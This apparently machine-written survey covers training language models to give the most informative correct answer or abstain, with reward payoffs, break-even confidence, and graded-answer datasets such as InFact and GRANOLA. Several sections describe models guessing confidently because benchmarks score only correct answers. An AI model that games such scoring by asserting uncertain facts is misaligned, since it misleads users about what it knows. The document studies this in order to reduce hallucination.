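# Training Language Models to Give Informative Factual Answers and to Abstain When They Would Be Wrong

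## What the trained model should do, and why ordinary training does not produce it

A language model is a program that predicts text, and an assistant such as ChatGPT is a language model trained further to reply to people. Such a model can answer many factual questions from memory, but some of its answers are false, and the false ones often read as smoothly as the true ones. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to train a model to give the most informative answer it can get right, and to decline to answer when it would be wrong.

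*InFact* (Cohen, Biswas and de Melo, 2025) uses the question "Where was Barack Obama born?" to show that some correct answers are more informative than others. "Kapiolani Medical Center, in Honolulu" is correct and very specific. "The United States" is also correct but tells most readers nothing new. "I don't know" is an abstention, a reply that declines to answer. It helps the reader little, but it asserts nothing false and shows that they need to look elsewhere. "Chicago" is a hallucination, a false statement that the model presents as fact. It is the worst of the four because a reader who needed to ask can't tell it from a good answer.

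That ranking puts correctness ahead of informativeness, which is how specific or complete a correct answer is. It won't suit every use. For example, the less specific answer is better on a form that asks for country of birth. Cohen and colleagues call the preference for the most informative correct answer an assumption, and acknowledge that some users may want something else. Under that assumption, the right answer depends on what the model knows. A model that doesn't know the hospital but knows the city well should answer "Honolulu". A model that knows neither should name the country, and abstain only if it is unsure of that too.

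### How a model holds facts, and how developers retrain it

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn a stretch of text into a probability for each possible next word. The first and longest stage of training, pretraining, adjusts the parameters over a huge body of text so that the words that really came next get higher probabilities. The model learns facts as a by-product of this process and does not store them in a table. After training on enough sentences that mention Obama's birth and Honolulu together, for example, it makes "Honolulu" a likely continuation of "Obama was born in". Exactly how the parameters encode such a fact remains unclear, but a suitable prompt can get the model to state it.

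The same process may explain why a model gives vaguer answers than it needs to. "Barack Obama" probably shares far more sentences with "the United States" than with the name of the hospital where he was born, so the model may name the country even when it could have named the hospital. Cohen and colleagues offer this explanation as motivation for their method and did not measure it.

After pretraining, developers mostly use three kinds of further training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they give the model a question with a target reply and raise the probability of that reply, word by word. Training minimizes the sum of −log p(reply | question) over the examples. The model learns to imitate the target reply whether or not it had already learned the fact in it.

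Preference tuning uses pairs of replies to the same question, one marked as better. The common version is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which raises the likelihood of the preferred reply relative to the other. A pair can, for example, rank "Honolulu" above "the United States", or "I don't know" above "Chicago", which a single target reply can't do.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies and a grader, which is a program or another model, labels each one. A rule turns the label into a reward, and training makes replies with high rewards more likely. The two relevant algorithms are Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and the newer Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several replies to one question and computes each reply's advantage as its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four replies is right, it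 gets a large positive advantage and each wrong reply gets a smaller negative one. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group's rewards don't change the model. Developers usually add a KL penalty, a term that discourages the model from drifting far from its starting version.

The bias toward guessing comes from the data and rewards developers usually use, not from these training methods themselves. SFT targets are nearly always answers. The human raters behind preference data often prefer confident, fluent replies to hedged ones, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how reward models learn this preference. Reinforcement learning commonly rewards only correct answers, and *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy-only training nearly eliminates abstention.

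### Why a pretrained model guesses

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known account of guessing. A revised version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). The account has two parts, one about pretraining and one about tests.

The pretraining half begins with a generous assumption, that the training text contains no errors. Divide all plausible texts into a valid set V and an error set E. Now set a quiz in which half the items are valid texts, drawn as they occur in the training distribution, and half are errors drawn evenly from E. Any language model can take this quiz: it marks a text valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

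error rate when generating ≥ 2 × (error rate on the quiz) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the texts above the threshold and their true total probability.

The proof handles the two kinds of quiz mistake separately. The first is an error classified as valid. It has a weight of 1/(2|E|) in the quiz, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the quiz error rate. The second is a valid text classified as an error because the model gives it too little probability. If δ is near zero, the model puts about as much total probability below the threshold as the true distribution does. Valid texts below the threshold can account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's probability, so the rest must be on errors.

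For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. δ should also be small after pretraining, since a large δ would mean that scaling the above-threshold probabilities up or down could still improve the training objective, so training had not reached its minimum. So wherever the model cannot tell true from false, it will generate falsehoods. OpenAI's plain-language explainer *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares this to sorting pet photos, where an algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs but cannot learn each pet's birthday from its picture.

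A second theorem says that, for arbitrary facts with no pattern behind them, the hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. It rests on Alan Turing's estimate that the fraction of a sample seen only once approximates the chance that the next draw will be something new. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

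Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in models small enough to control. They trained word-pair models on 10,000 film records at a time and varied how often each record repeated. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0 to 100%, hallucination rose from about 0 to about 50%. It also rose in fine-tuned transformers (the architecture of current language models). Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which deliberately worsens calibration, cut hallucination by up to 40%. These are toy settings, but both quantities in the theorem affected hallucination in the direction it predicts.

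The result applies only to calibrated models. A model that replies "I don't know" to everything never errs, and neither does a lookup table with a calculator attached that declines everything else, so Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, fresh from pretraining. They also concede that the result fits citations poorly. Books and articles are mentioned in many places, so few should appear only once in the training data, yet models have been notorious for inventing references. They suggest that the network represents such facts badly. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the 2024 framework by Kalai and Vempala, which the theorem extends, a fact is whatever the document distribution contains, with no separate notion of truth. Real training text repeats many falsehoods, which the theorem does not address beyond a remark that they make matters worse.

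### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

Later training could in principle remove the guesses, but most tests reward them. These tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, so "I don't know" always scores zero, while a random birthday scores a point one time in 365. On every such test, a model that guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that always flags its uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may still score "I don't know" below a fair reply with factual errors. Developers use these scores to choose data, methods and which model to release, so the tests encourage guessing even if nobody trains on them.

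They also ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the remaining 63.2%. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined 2.6%. When the prompt stated that only correct answers earn credit and asked for a best guess, GPT-5-mini got more right than o4-mini, 21.8% to 20.2%. The original gap in accuracy reflected o4-mini's greater willingness to guess, not greater knowledge. They propose penalizing errors and stating the penalty in the question.

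The point about scoring is simple arithmetic and hard to dispute. The claim that scoring explains why hallucination persists is less certain, because it depends on how laboratories behave. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but do not separate their effects by experiment.

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the incentive account altogether. They argue that a transformer always has to produce some continuation, and that its probabilities reflect how densely the training data covers similar text, not whether the model knows the answer. In their view, training can teach the model to say "I don't know" only as another pattern, and nothing inside the model determines when those words are warranted. They conclude that only an external checker can stop hallucination,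 and they report perfect abstention precision for theirs, which checks claims against a structured body of facts.

Kalai and colleagues also hold that pretraining produces errors whatever the incentives, and an external checker is reasonable where somebody has already written the facts down. But the stronger claim, that a model has no basis for choosing when to abstain, fits the SimpleQA figures badly. If o4-mini had withheld answers at random until it answered as few questions as GPT-5-mini, its correct answers would have fallen from 20.6% of the questions to about 8%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly, and the two models score about the same when told to guess. So GPT-5-mini must have tended to abstain on questions it would have gotten wrong. This is only one comparison between two models, but it is enough reason to measure how well models choose when to abstain rather than assume in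 advance that they can't.

### Measuring answers and abstentions together

In 1970, C. K. Chow analyzed the tradeoff between errors and rejections for classifiers that can decline to answer. An early landmark for language models was *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. *TruthfulQA* counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false. A model that replied "No comment" to every question would therefore be perfectly truthful, so informativeness was scored separately. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave the true but uninformative answer that you smash a mirror, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The best model tested gave true answers 58% of the time, but answers that were both true and informative only 21% of the time; the human participant scored 94% and 87%. An answer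 counted as informative if it roughly bore on the question, so "the United States" would presumably have qualified. Later work graded correct answers by how much they tell the reader, and trained models to abstain, first with SFT on "I don't know" targets and then with reinforcement learning.

Work on abstention now mostly uses four measures. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers instead of abstaining. Selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong, and precision is the share that are correct, so the two sum to one. Recall is the share of *all* questions that the model answers correctly, so it equals coverage times precision. Most benchmarks report recall as "accuracy".

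*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses two imaginary models to show how badly one number can mislead. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right. The other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The table lists them beside the two real models from SimpleQA.

| Model | Coverage | Selective risk | Precision | Recall | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
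|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary, cautious | 5% | 1% | 99% | 4.95% | 0.05% |
| Imaginary, forthcoming | 80% | 10% | 90% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.8% | 56.5% | 43.5% | 16.0% | 20.8% |
| o4-mini | 97.4% | 78.9% | 21.1% | 20.6% | 76.8% |

Over 10,000 questions, the cautious model gives 495 correct answers and 5 wrong ones, while the forthcoming model gives 7,200 correct answers and 800 wrong ones. The cautious model does far better on the number of wrong answers but far worse on recall.

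Combining the columns into a single score requires choosing how much an abstention is worth, so it doesn't settle the question. An abstention counts the same as a wrong answer in recall and the same as a correct answer in the overall rate of wrong answers. Subtracting that rate from recall puts an abstention halfway between a wrong answer and a correct one. A model can lower its overall rate of wrong answers without any skill by declining questions at random.

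You also can't tell from either score which model is better at choosing what to decline. The model that answers more questions might also be 99% right if it kept only the 5% of answers it was most confident in. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare selective risk at matched coverage, which means they have both methods answer the same share of questions and then count the errors.

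## Setting the payoffs for full answers, vague answers, abstentions and errors

Reinforcement learning uses a single number to score each reply, so the designer has to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than "I don't know". The simplest scheme gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for a wrong answer, where L is the error penalty.

### The break-even confidence

Suppose a model's best answer has probability q of being right. Answering then has an expected score of

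q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−L) = q − L(1 − q)

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is the better choice when q − L(1 − q) > 0, which rearranges to

q > L/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the break-even confidence. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the general rule for pattern-recognition systems. The system rejects an item when the probability of its most likely label is below a threshold set by the relative penalties for errors and rejections.

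| Error penalty L | Break-even confidence | Expected score if 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The top row is ordinary accuracy scoring, which always favors a guess. At L = 9, a model that is 80% sure should abstain, even though its answer would usually be right.

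L is also the number of correct answers a developer is willing to lose to prevent one error. For example, if a model is exactly 75% sure of its answer to each of four questions and declines them all, it gives up three correct answers and avoids one wrong one on average, which is an even trade when L = 3.

The break-even confidence is a minimum for each answer, so the average confidence will usually be higher. A model with a threshold of 0.75 might give three answers at 0.76, 0.90 and 0.99, for an expected precision of 88%. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) uses this to turn the threshold into a guarantee about precision. If the probabilities are true and every answer is at or above the threshold, the share of answers that are right must be at least the threshold too.

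Even a small penalty for errors can reverse a ranking of models. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini then averages 0.160 − 0.208L and o4-mini, the older model, averages 0.206 − 0.768L. o4-mini leads when L = 0, but GPT-5-mini overtakes it once L passes about 0.08. At L = 1 they score −0.05 and −0.56, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would beat both. The comparison is a little unfair because the models were not told about a penalty in their prompts.

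### The same rule on other scales

Some researchers prefer to build the threshold directly into the payoffs. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, give 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. The expected score of answering is then

q(1 − t) − (1 − q)t = q − t

and the break-even confidence is simply t. At t = 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85. Averaged over a whole test, this score equals coverage × (precision − t). A model therefore scores above zero only if its precision exceeds the threshold, however many questions it answers.

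In their *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues use another version, which gives 1 for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. They find this version easier to explain. If abstaining earns 75% credit, for example, you should guess only when you are more than 75% likely to be right.

If a correct answer scores a, an abstention b and an error c, answering scores better on average than abstaining when the model's confidence is above (b − c)/(a − c). Multiplying all three scores by a positive number or adding a constant to them leaves this threshold unchanged, so payoffs that differ only in these ways give an ideal decision-maker the same rule. In actual training, the scale matters because large penalties can outweigh the other learning signals.

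The general formula also applies when an abstention itself does harm. Scoring an abstention as 0 only sets a reference point. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and an error scores −3. If an abstention scores −0.5 instead of 0, because the user loses time looking elsewhere, the break-even confidence falls from 0.75 to 0.625.

### Paying less for vaguer answers

So far every correct answer has earned the same. "The United States" would score as much as "Honolulu", and a model could keep its score up by retreating to the vaguest answer that still counts. Cohen and colleagues therefore sort the correct answers to each question into an answer hierarchy, with the most informative at level 1, and reward a reply as follows:

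- 1/√j for a correct answer at level j
- 0 for an abstention
- −1 for anything else

An answer at level j that is right with probability q has an expected score of q/√j − (1 − q), or q(1 + 1/√j) − 1. Setting this to zero gives a break-even confidence of √j/(1 + √j).

| Level j | Reward if correct | Break-even confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
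| 9 | 0.33 | 0.75 |

Vaguer answers need more confidence because the penalty for an error is 1 at every level, while the reward for a correct answer shrinks as answers get vaguer. At level 4 the penalty is twice the reward, just as if L were 2. Level 9 is not unusual, since questions in the InFact training set have 8.9 levels on average. In practice a vaguer answer is also more likely to be right, so it often meets its higher threshold more easily.

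When several answers exceed the threshold, each is better than abstaining, but the model still has to choose among them. Suppose that, when asked where Obama was born, it has a 30% chance of naming the right hospital, a 60% chance of naming the right city and a 95% chance of naming the right country.

| Answer | Level | Chance of being right | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40 |
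| City | 2 | 0.60 | 0.42 − 0.40 = 0.02 |
| Country | 3 | 0.95 | 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50 |

The country wins easily. The city barely beats an abstention, and the hospital does worse than one.

If q is the probability that the city is correct, naming it has an expected score of 1.71q − 1, which exceeds 0.50 only when q is above about 0.88. This threshold is high because naming the city instead of the country raises the reward by only 0.13 if both are right, but lowers it by 1.58 if the city is wrong and the country is right. An ideal model trained on this reward would still answer "the United States" when it assigned Honolulu an 80% probability, though many readers would prefer the city.

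Making the discount for vagueness steeper does little to make the model's answers more specific. Replacing 1/√j with 1/j cuts the reward for naming the country to 0.33, but it also cuts the reward for naming the city to 0.50, and the city still needs a probability of about 0.84. Lowering the error penalty helps somewhat more. With the original discount and no error penalty, the city needs a probability of 0.78. A higher error penalty makes the model abstain more and also makes its answers vaguer, so the penalty and the discount can't be set independently.

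Another drawback of using levels is that the reward depends on an answer's rank, which is only a rough guide to how informative the answer is. If whoever builds the data adds "Hawaii" as a separate level between the city and the country, "the United States" drops from level 3 to level 4 and its reward falls from 0.58 to 0.50, even though the answer is as informative as before.

The scheme also gives no separate credit for a hedged reply such as "in the United States, I would guess Honolulu". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own scoring. They deliberately kept the three outcomes simple, but would like tests to handle phrases like "I would guess" as well.

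### Lists and partly correct answers

Cohen and colleagues apply the same reward to questions with several correct answers, such as which awards Obama has received. The complete list is at level 1, lists missing one item are at level 2, and so on down to single items. If there are eight correct items, an answer that gives only one of them is at level 8 and earns 1/√8, or 0.35. A list of seven correct items and one false one is not in the hierarchy, so it earns −1, the same as a list of eight false items.

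This makes adding an item very risky at first. If a model is certain of one item, adding a correct second item raises the reward only from 0.35 to 0.38, so the model should add it only if it is more than 98% confident in it. Adding a correct eighth item completes the list and raises the reward from 0.71 to 1, so 85% confidence is enough.

The result is an odd jump from naming one item to naming all of them. Suppose a model has eight candidate items, each with the same independent chance of being right. If that chance is below 74%, the model should abstain. Between 74% and about 94.6% it should name exactly one item, and above that it should name all eight. Lists of two to seven items are never the best choice. At 90% per item, naming one item has an expected score of 0.22, while naming all eight has an expected score of −0.14, even though the full list would contain 7.2 correct items on average.

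Real items differ in difficulty, and errors on them are often correlated, so a trained model won't follow this pattern exactly. But grading the whole list as one answer still creates the incentive. Cohen and colleagues, who assumed that users want only fully correct answers, note that training may teach a model to abstain when it could have given a partly correct answer.

All-or-nothing grading makes sense when one false item can do serious damage, as in a list of medicines that are safe for a particular patient. It makes much less sense for a list of awards, where a developer could score each item separately, with +1 if it is right and −L if it is wrong. Expected scores add up, so each item then has its own break-even confidence of L/(1 + L), whatever else is on the list. At L = 1, the model with 90% confidence in each item should name all eight, although 57% of such lists would contain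 at least one false item.

### Who should choose the penalty

The penalty for an error determines how confident a model must be to answer, so choosing the penalty requires judging how much harm an error would do. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, suggest L = 100 for medical diagnosis and L = 1 for homework help. A model should then be 99% sure before offering a diagnosis and 50% sure before helping with homework. They also consider the time needed to check an answer, which can be milliseconds for trivia and hours for a formal proof. By that standard, InFact's fixed penalty of 1 is suitable for a quiz but dangerously low for clinical use.

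Even within one subject, the stakes depend on who is asking and why. In *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym with a false statement about how many people an elevator can carry. They point out that OpenAI's published guidance for its models only ranks the outcomes, with a correct answer best, no answer second and a wrong answer last. Any L above zero is consistent with that ranking, so the break-even confidence could be anywhere between 0 and 1.

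A developer training a general assistant can't know these costs in advance. A hospital or a quiz app that uses the model has a much better idea of them. This is a good reason to leave the penalty adjustable, and the easiest place to put it is the prompt. In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues propose adding a sentence to each test question that gives the threshold and the points for each outcome. They suggest thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. (The preprint gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, a slip for 3.)

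The argument for stating the penalty in the question is partly about fairness. Several national exams in India deduct marks for wrong answers and explain this in their instructions. If the penalty is hidden, a model that abstains often scores best under some penalties and a model that rarely abstains scores best under others, and no imperfect model can score best under all of them. If the question includes the penalty, a single model can adjust how often it abstains and could in principle score best under every penalty.

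The experiment in *Nature* gives some support for this. Kalai and colleagues tested a safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the SimpleQA questions. The model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. When the prompt gave no scoring rule, the safeguard reduced errors but lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer judging it by accuracy would have rejected it. When the prompt stated the rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty tested, including L = 0, where the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

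However, stating the penalty is not enough to make a model answer accordingly. Without the safeguard, the four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but all of them scored below zero at L = 3 and L = 9, worse than if they had abstained every time. Mohamadi and colleagues found an even weaker response when they told 11 frontier models the penalty on math, medical and science questions. Even with penalties as high as 100, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong. At that penalty, a model that got 90% right and 10% wrong would average −9.1.

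Training can make a model more responsive to a stated target. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained a small model with a different target in each prompt. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its precision from about 68% to 81%. Most users never state a target, as Kalai and colleagues concede, so someone still has to choose a sensible default.

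### What the rule assumes

An ideal model given a target of 0.9 would have a precision of at least 90%, but this model reached 81%. The derivation assumes that q is the true probability of being right and that the model always makes the choice with the higher expected score. He and colleagues call these assumptions idealized and offer no guarantee for a trained model. Terven and colleagues likewise note that their payoffs favor abstaining when a model is likely to be wrong but don't ensure that the model estimates that likelihood accurately.

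Errors in q can greatly reduce the average payoff. With L = 3, a model that is 90% confident in a set of answers has an expected payoff of 0.60 per answer. If only 70% of the answers are right, the actual average is −0.20, and the model should have abstained. A model that is 60% confident abstains, and if 90% of its answers would have been right, it gives up an average of 0.60 per question.

If a model overstates its confidence by a similar amount everywhere, a developer can compensate by raising the threshold. That doesn't work if it is overconfident about birthdays and underconfident about capitals, because birthdays then need a higher threshold than capitals. And if the model is equally confident in all its answers, right or wrong, no penalty can make it abstain only when it would be wrong, because it will answer either every question or none.

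## Building questions whose correct answers are ranked by informativeness

To reward a model more for answering "Honolulu" than "the United States", researchers need training questions that list both correct answers and rank them by informativeness. Most question sets give a single reference answer, so researchers have had to add the others themselves.

### Three ways for an answer to tell more

Cohen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of question. Some, such as where Obama was born, have answers at finer or coarser levels of detail. Some, such as which awards he has received, have several correct answers. Others can be answered in few words or many. For example, a model asked for the location of Australia's capital might reply "Canberra", or might write that the city lies inland, about 150 km from the coast, among mountains.

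Levels of detail and lists can be ranked in training data because there is a clear test: one answer is more informative than another if it implies the other but not the reverse. For example, being born in Honolulu implies being born in the United States, and winning two awards implies winning each of them. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) describe this in terms of possibilities. A more precise claim leaves fewer of them open, and an abstention leaves them all open. Extra words make an answer more informative only if they rule something out. The description of Canberra is longer than the name but could fit other cities, so its length doesn't determine its rank. InFact's training questions come from datasets about detail and lists, with no separate source for descriptions.

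Here are two small hierarchies built by hand, one of each kind.

| Level | When did Apollo 11 land on the Moon? | Which countries make up the United Kingdom? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | July 20, 1969 | England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland |
| 2 | July 1969 | Any three of them (4 combinations) |
| 3 | 1969 | Any two (6 combinations) |
| 4 | The 1960s | Any one (4 answers) |

The dates don't get as broad as "the twentieth century" because most people could guess that from the question. Each level also needs alternative wordings, such as "20 July 1969".

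### GRANOLA QA and the knowledge that single answers hide

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, built a dataset of questions with answers at several levels of detail. They call the approach GRANOLA QA, short for "granularity of labels". They started from EntityQuestions, a set of questions generated from Wikidata, a free database of facts. For each question, they looked up Wikidata's short descriptions of the subject and the answer, because most of the facts in a database, such as a poet's shoe size, make poor answers. They then prompted Google's PaLM 2-L model to use these descriptions to list answers from finest to coarsest, stopping before any that a person could guess from the question alone. For "Where was Fiona Lewis born?" the list is "Westcliff-on-Sea", "Essex" and "England".

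This produced 12,452 questions with an average of 2.9 answers each. Yona and colleagues checked 124 of the questions by hand and found every answer factually correct. About 6% of cases included a trivial answer, such as "a music label" for a question about which label represents a singer. Another 9% had answers in the wrong order, such as "a public university" ranked as more specific than "a public university in Utah".

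They score a reply in two ways. Accuracy is 1 if the reply matches an answer at any level. Informativeness depends on the finest level j that it matches:

informativeness = exp(−λ(j − 1))

The builder chooses λ, which sets how fast credit falls. At λ = 0.5, the first three levels earn 1, 0.61 and 0.37. Abstentions don't count toward accuracy. They earn no informativeness, and neither do wrong answers, so a model trained on informativeness alone would have no reason to abstain. InFact's level-based reward avoids this by subtracting a point for each wrong answer.

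With ordinary decoding, accepting coarser answers raised the accuracy of PaLM 2 models by only about 5 points. Most of their errors were specific answers that were wrong at every level of detail. When Yona and colleagues asked ChatGPT for the birth date of Mark Bils, an economist, its replies included March 22, May 19 and August 15, all in 1958. The year is correct, but a grader would mark each of these dates wrong.

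To recover such knowledge, they introduced Decoding with Response Aggregation (DRAG), which samples several replies and then prompts a model for the most specific answer consistent with all of them, or "I don't know" if the replies have nothing useful in common. The three dates become "1958". If the replies to a birthplace question are Hamburg, Hamburg, Bonn and Berlin, DRAG should return "Germany", whereas a majority vote would return "Hamburg".

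With DRAG, accepting coarser answers raised accuracy by nearly 20 points. The medium-sized PaLM 2 model gave wrong answers to 50% of questions under ordinary decoding and to 35–37% with either DRAG or a prompt that allowed abstention. But with DRAG it abstained on only about 7% of questions and gave correct coarse answers to about 20%, while with the prompt it abstained on about 20% and gave correct coarse answers to 5%. So when the model can only answer in full or abstain, it abstains on many questions where it could have said something true and useful.

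Some of that gain may come from guessing. Yona and colleagues note that a model could answer "Russia" because a person's name sounds Russian, while guessing the right city would be much harder. This matters more in training than in testing, since a reward for correct countries would also reward guessing from names. Dataset builders could check for such guessing by asking about invented people with similar names.

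### Later work on backing off

Jiang and colleagues also used sampled answers to produce less specific ones, but they controlled how much less specific the answers became. They drew 100 answers to each SimpleQA question from Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and grouped those that meant the same thing. Starting with the most common answer, they added the other groups in order of how close they were to it in meaning. If the most common date for Brexit was 2020, for example, 2019 would be added before 2016 even if 2016 came up more often. GPT-4o then wrote a claim to cover the set at each step. They used half the questions to find how many of the samples a claim had to cover to reach a target accuracy, and accuracy on the other half was close to the target.

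Telling Llama to be less specific worked poorly, partly because it often replaced names with "someone" or "something". Jiang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on 3,770 examples from their procedure. The tuned model could still produce empty answers. Given the claim that Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994, and asked for a confident version, it wrote that the birthday was "not a typical or common birthdate". This answer is less specific but useless, so a hierarchy needs a minimum level of informativeness below which answers get no credit.

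Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, apply the same idea to single claims within long answers, and have the model write a sequence of increasingly vague versions of each claim. They checked 582 steps by hand and found that in 96.2% of them the new version was less specific than the previous one and followed from it. A language model can therefore draft hierarchies with little effort, but the drafts need checking. The sequences averaged about four steps, so if errors were independent, roughly one in seven sequences would contain a bad step.

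### Turning lists into levels

InFact draws on two datasets for questions with several answers. In one of them, *QAMPARI*, Amouyal, Wolfson and colleagues (2022) generated questions such as "Who was drafted by the Brooklyn Nets?" from Wikidata and Wikipedia tables. For the Wikidata questions, they chose 135 relations, such as receiving an award, and wrote a question template for each. They kept a question only if it had at least five answers and an automatic checker found support in Wikipedia for at least 80% of them. They also combined relations to ask, for example, which films one person both produced and directed. The training set has 61,911 questions, averaging about 13 answers each.

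*RoMQA* (Zhong, Shi and colleagues, 2022; spelled "RoMEQA" in the InFact paper) combines up to four conditions from Wikidata, including negative ones. One question asks for Western classical pianists who were not born in Paris. Crowdworkers wrote the questions, and two more workers had to agree that each matched its conditions. The median question has 11 answers, but some very long lists raise the mean to 108.6.

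Cohen and colleagues randomly sampled 1,000 questions from each of the three datasets. GRANOLA's answers already came in levels, so the researchers only had to rank the list answers, from single items through pairs and triplets to the full list.

A list of n items has 2ⁿ − 1 possible combinations, ignoring order, which is 15 for the countries of the United Kingdom and 8,191 for a typical QAMPARI question with 13 answers. The published averages for InFact's dataset, 8.9 levels per question and 4.6 answers per level, are far too low for complete hierarchies. With one level per item, random samples from the three sources should average about 42 levels. Even lists short enough to average 8.9 levels would have hundreds of combinations per level. The dataset must therefore use shortened or unusually short lists and leave out most combinations.

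If the grader looks for a reply among the stored combinations, a correct pair that is missing will score −1, which could cause errors in training. Storing only the individual items is safer. A reply that names k of the n items, with no wrong ones, then belongs at level n − k + 1.

### Answers that have no natural order

Implication can't rank every pair of correct answers. The Bengali writer Michael Madhusudan Dutta was both a poet and a dramatist, and neither description implies the other. Whoever builds the question must either rank one above the other arbitrarily or put them on the same level. Ranking lists by the number of items puts "England and Wales" above "Scotland", even though neither answer implies the other.

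An incomplete list can also mislead. A reader told that "England" makes up the United Kingdom would probably take the answer as complete, which would make it false. But Zhong and colleagues note that someone asking for British footballers may want only a few examples. Question writers can avoid much of this ambiguity by including "name one" or "name all" in the question.

Even when the order of the answers is clear, an answer's level number depends on how finely the builder divides them. Cohen and colleagues, for example, give Obama's birthplace three levels in one illustration and four in another.

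Goren and colleagues suggest measuring information by how many things a claim rules out:

information = 1 − log(number that fit the claim) / log(number of that type)

Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28. Adding a level between them changes neither score, and scores can be compared across unrelated questions. But the counts depend on which people Wikidata includes, and the formula gives everyone in it equal probability.

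*Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models (2025)* instead scores replies by the ancestors they share with the correct answer in a hierarchy. Hierarchical precision is the share of the reply's path that is also on the correct path, and hierarchical recall is the share of the correct path that the reply covers. Suppose the correct path runs from the United States through Hawaii and Honolulu to the hospital. "The United States" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/4, while "Chicago", reached through Illinois, has 1/3 and 1/4. Their harmonic means are 0.40 and 0.29. The harmonic mean is a reasonable measure of near misses but a poor reward here, because the false answer gets about 70% as much as the true one.

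Automatic similarity scores can't replace ranked answers. Yona and colleagues used BLEURT, which scores how close two texts are in meaning, to compare replies with the most specific answer. Correct but coarser replies averaged 0.28, barely above the 0.26 for wrong ones. In *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026), an automatic score called CAP averaged 48.9 for Gemini 2.0 Flash's partial answers but only 44.1 for its valid answers with extra material.

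### Errors in the answer key

One of the two hierarchies that Cohen and colleagues give as examples appears to be wrong. It lists Luke Prokopec, a former baseball pitcher, as born in Blackwood, Caerphilly County Borough, Wales, but he was born in Blackwood, South Australia. Under InFact's reward, a model would lose a point for answering "Australia" and gain credit for answering "Wales".

The likely cause is ambiguous names. When Yona and colleagues built GRANOLA's dataset, about 30% of names matched several Wikidata entries, and they used the entry with the lowest identification number. They then had a language model flag descriptions that didn't fit the question, such as a description of a 2004 film in a question about the author of the novel *Enduring Love*, and removed 1,409 questions. This check would easily miss the wrong Blackwood, since someone could be born in either one. Linking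 each question to its database entry from the start, instead of searching by name, would prevent the error.

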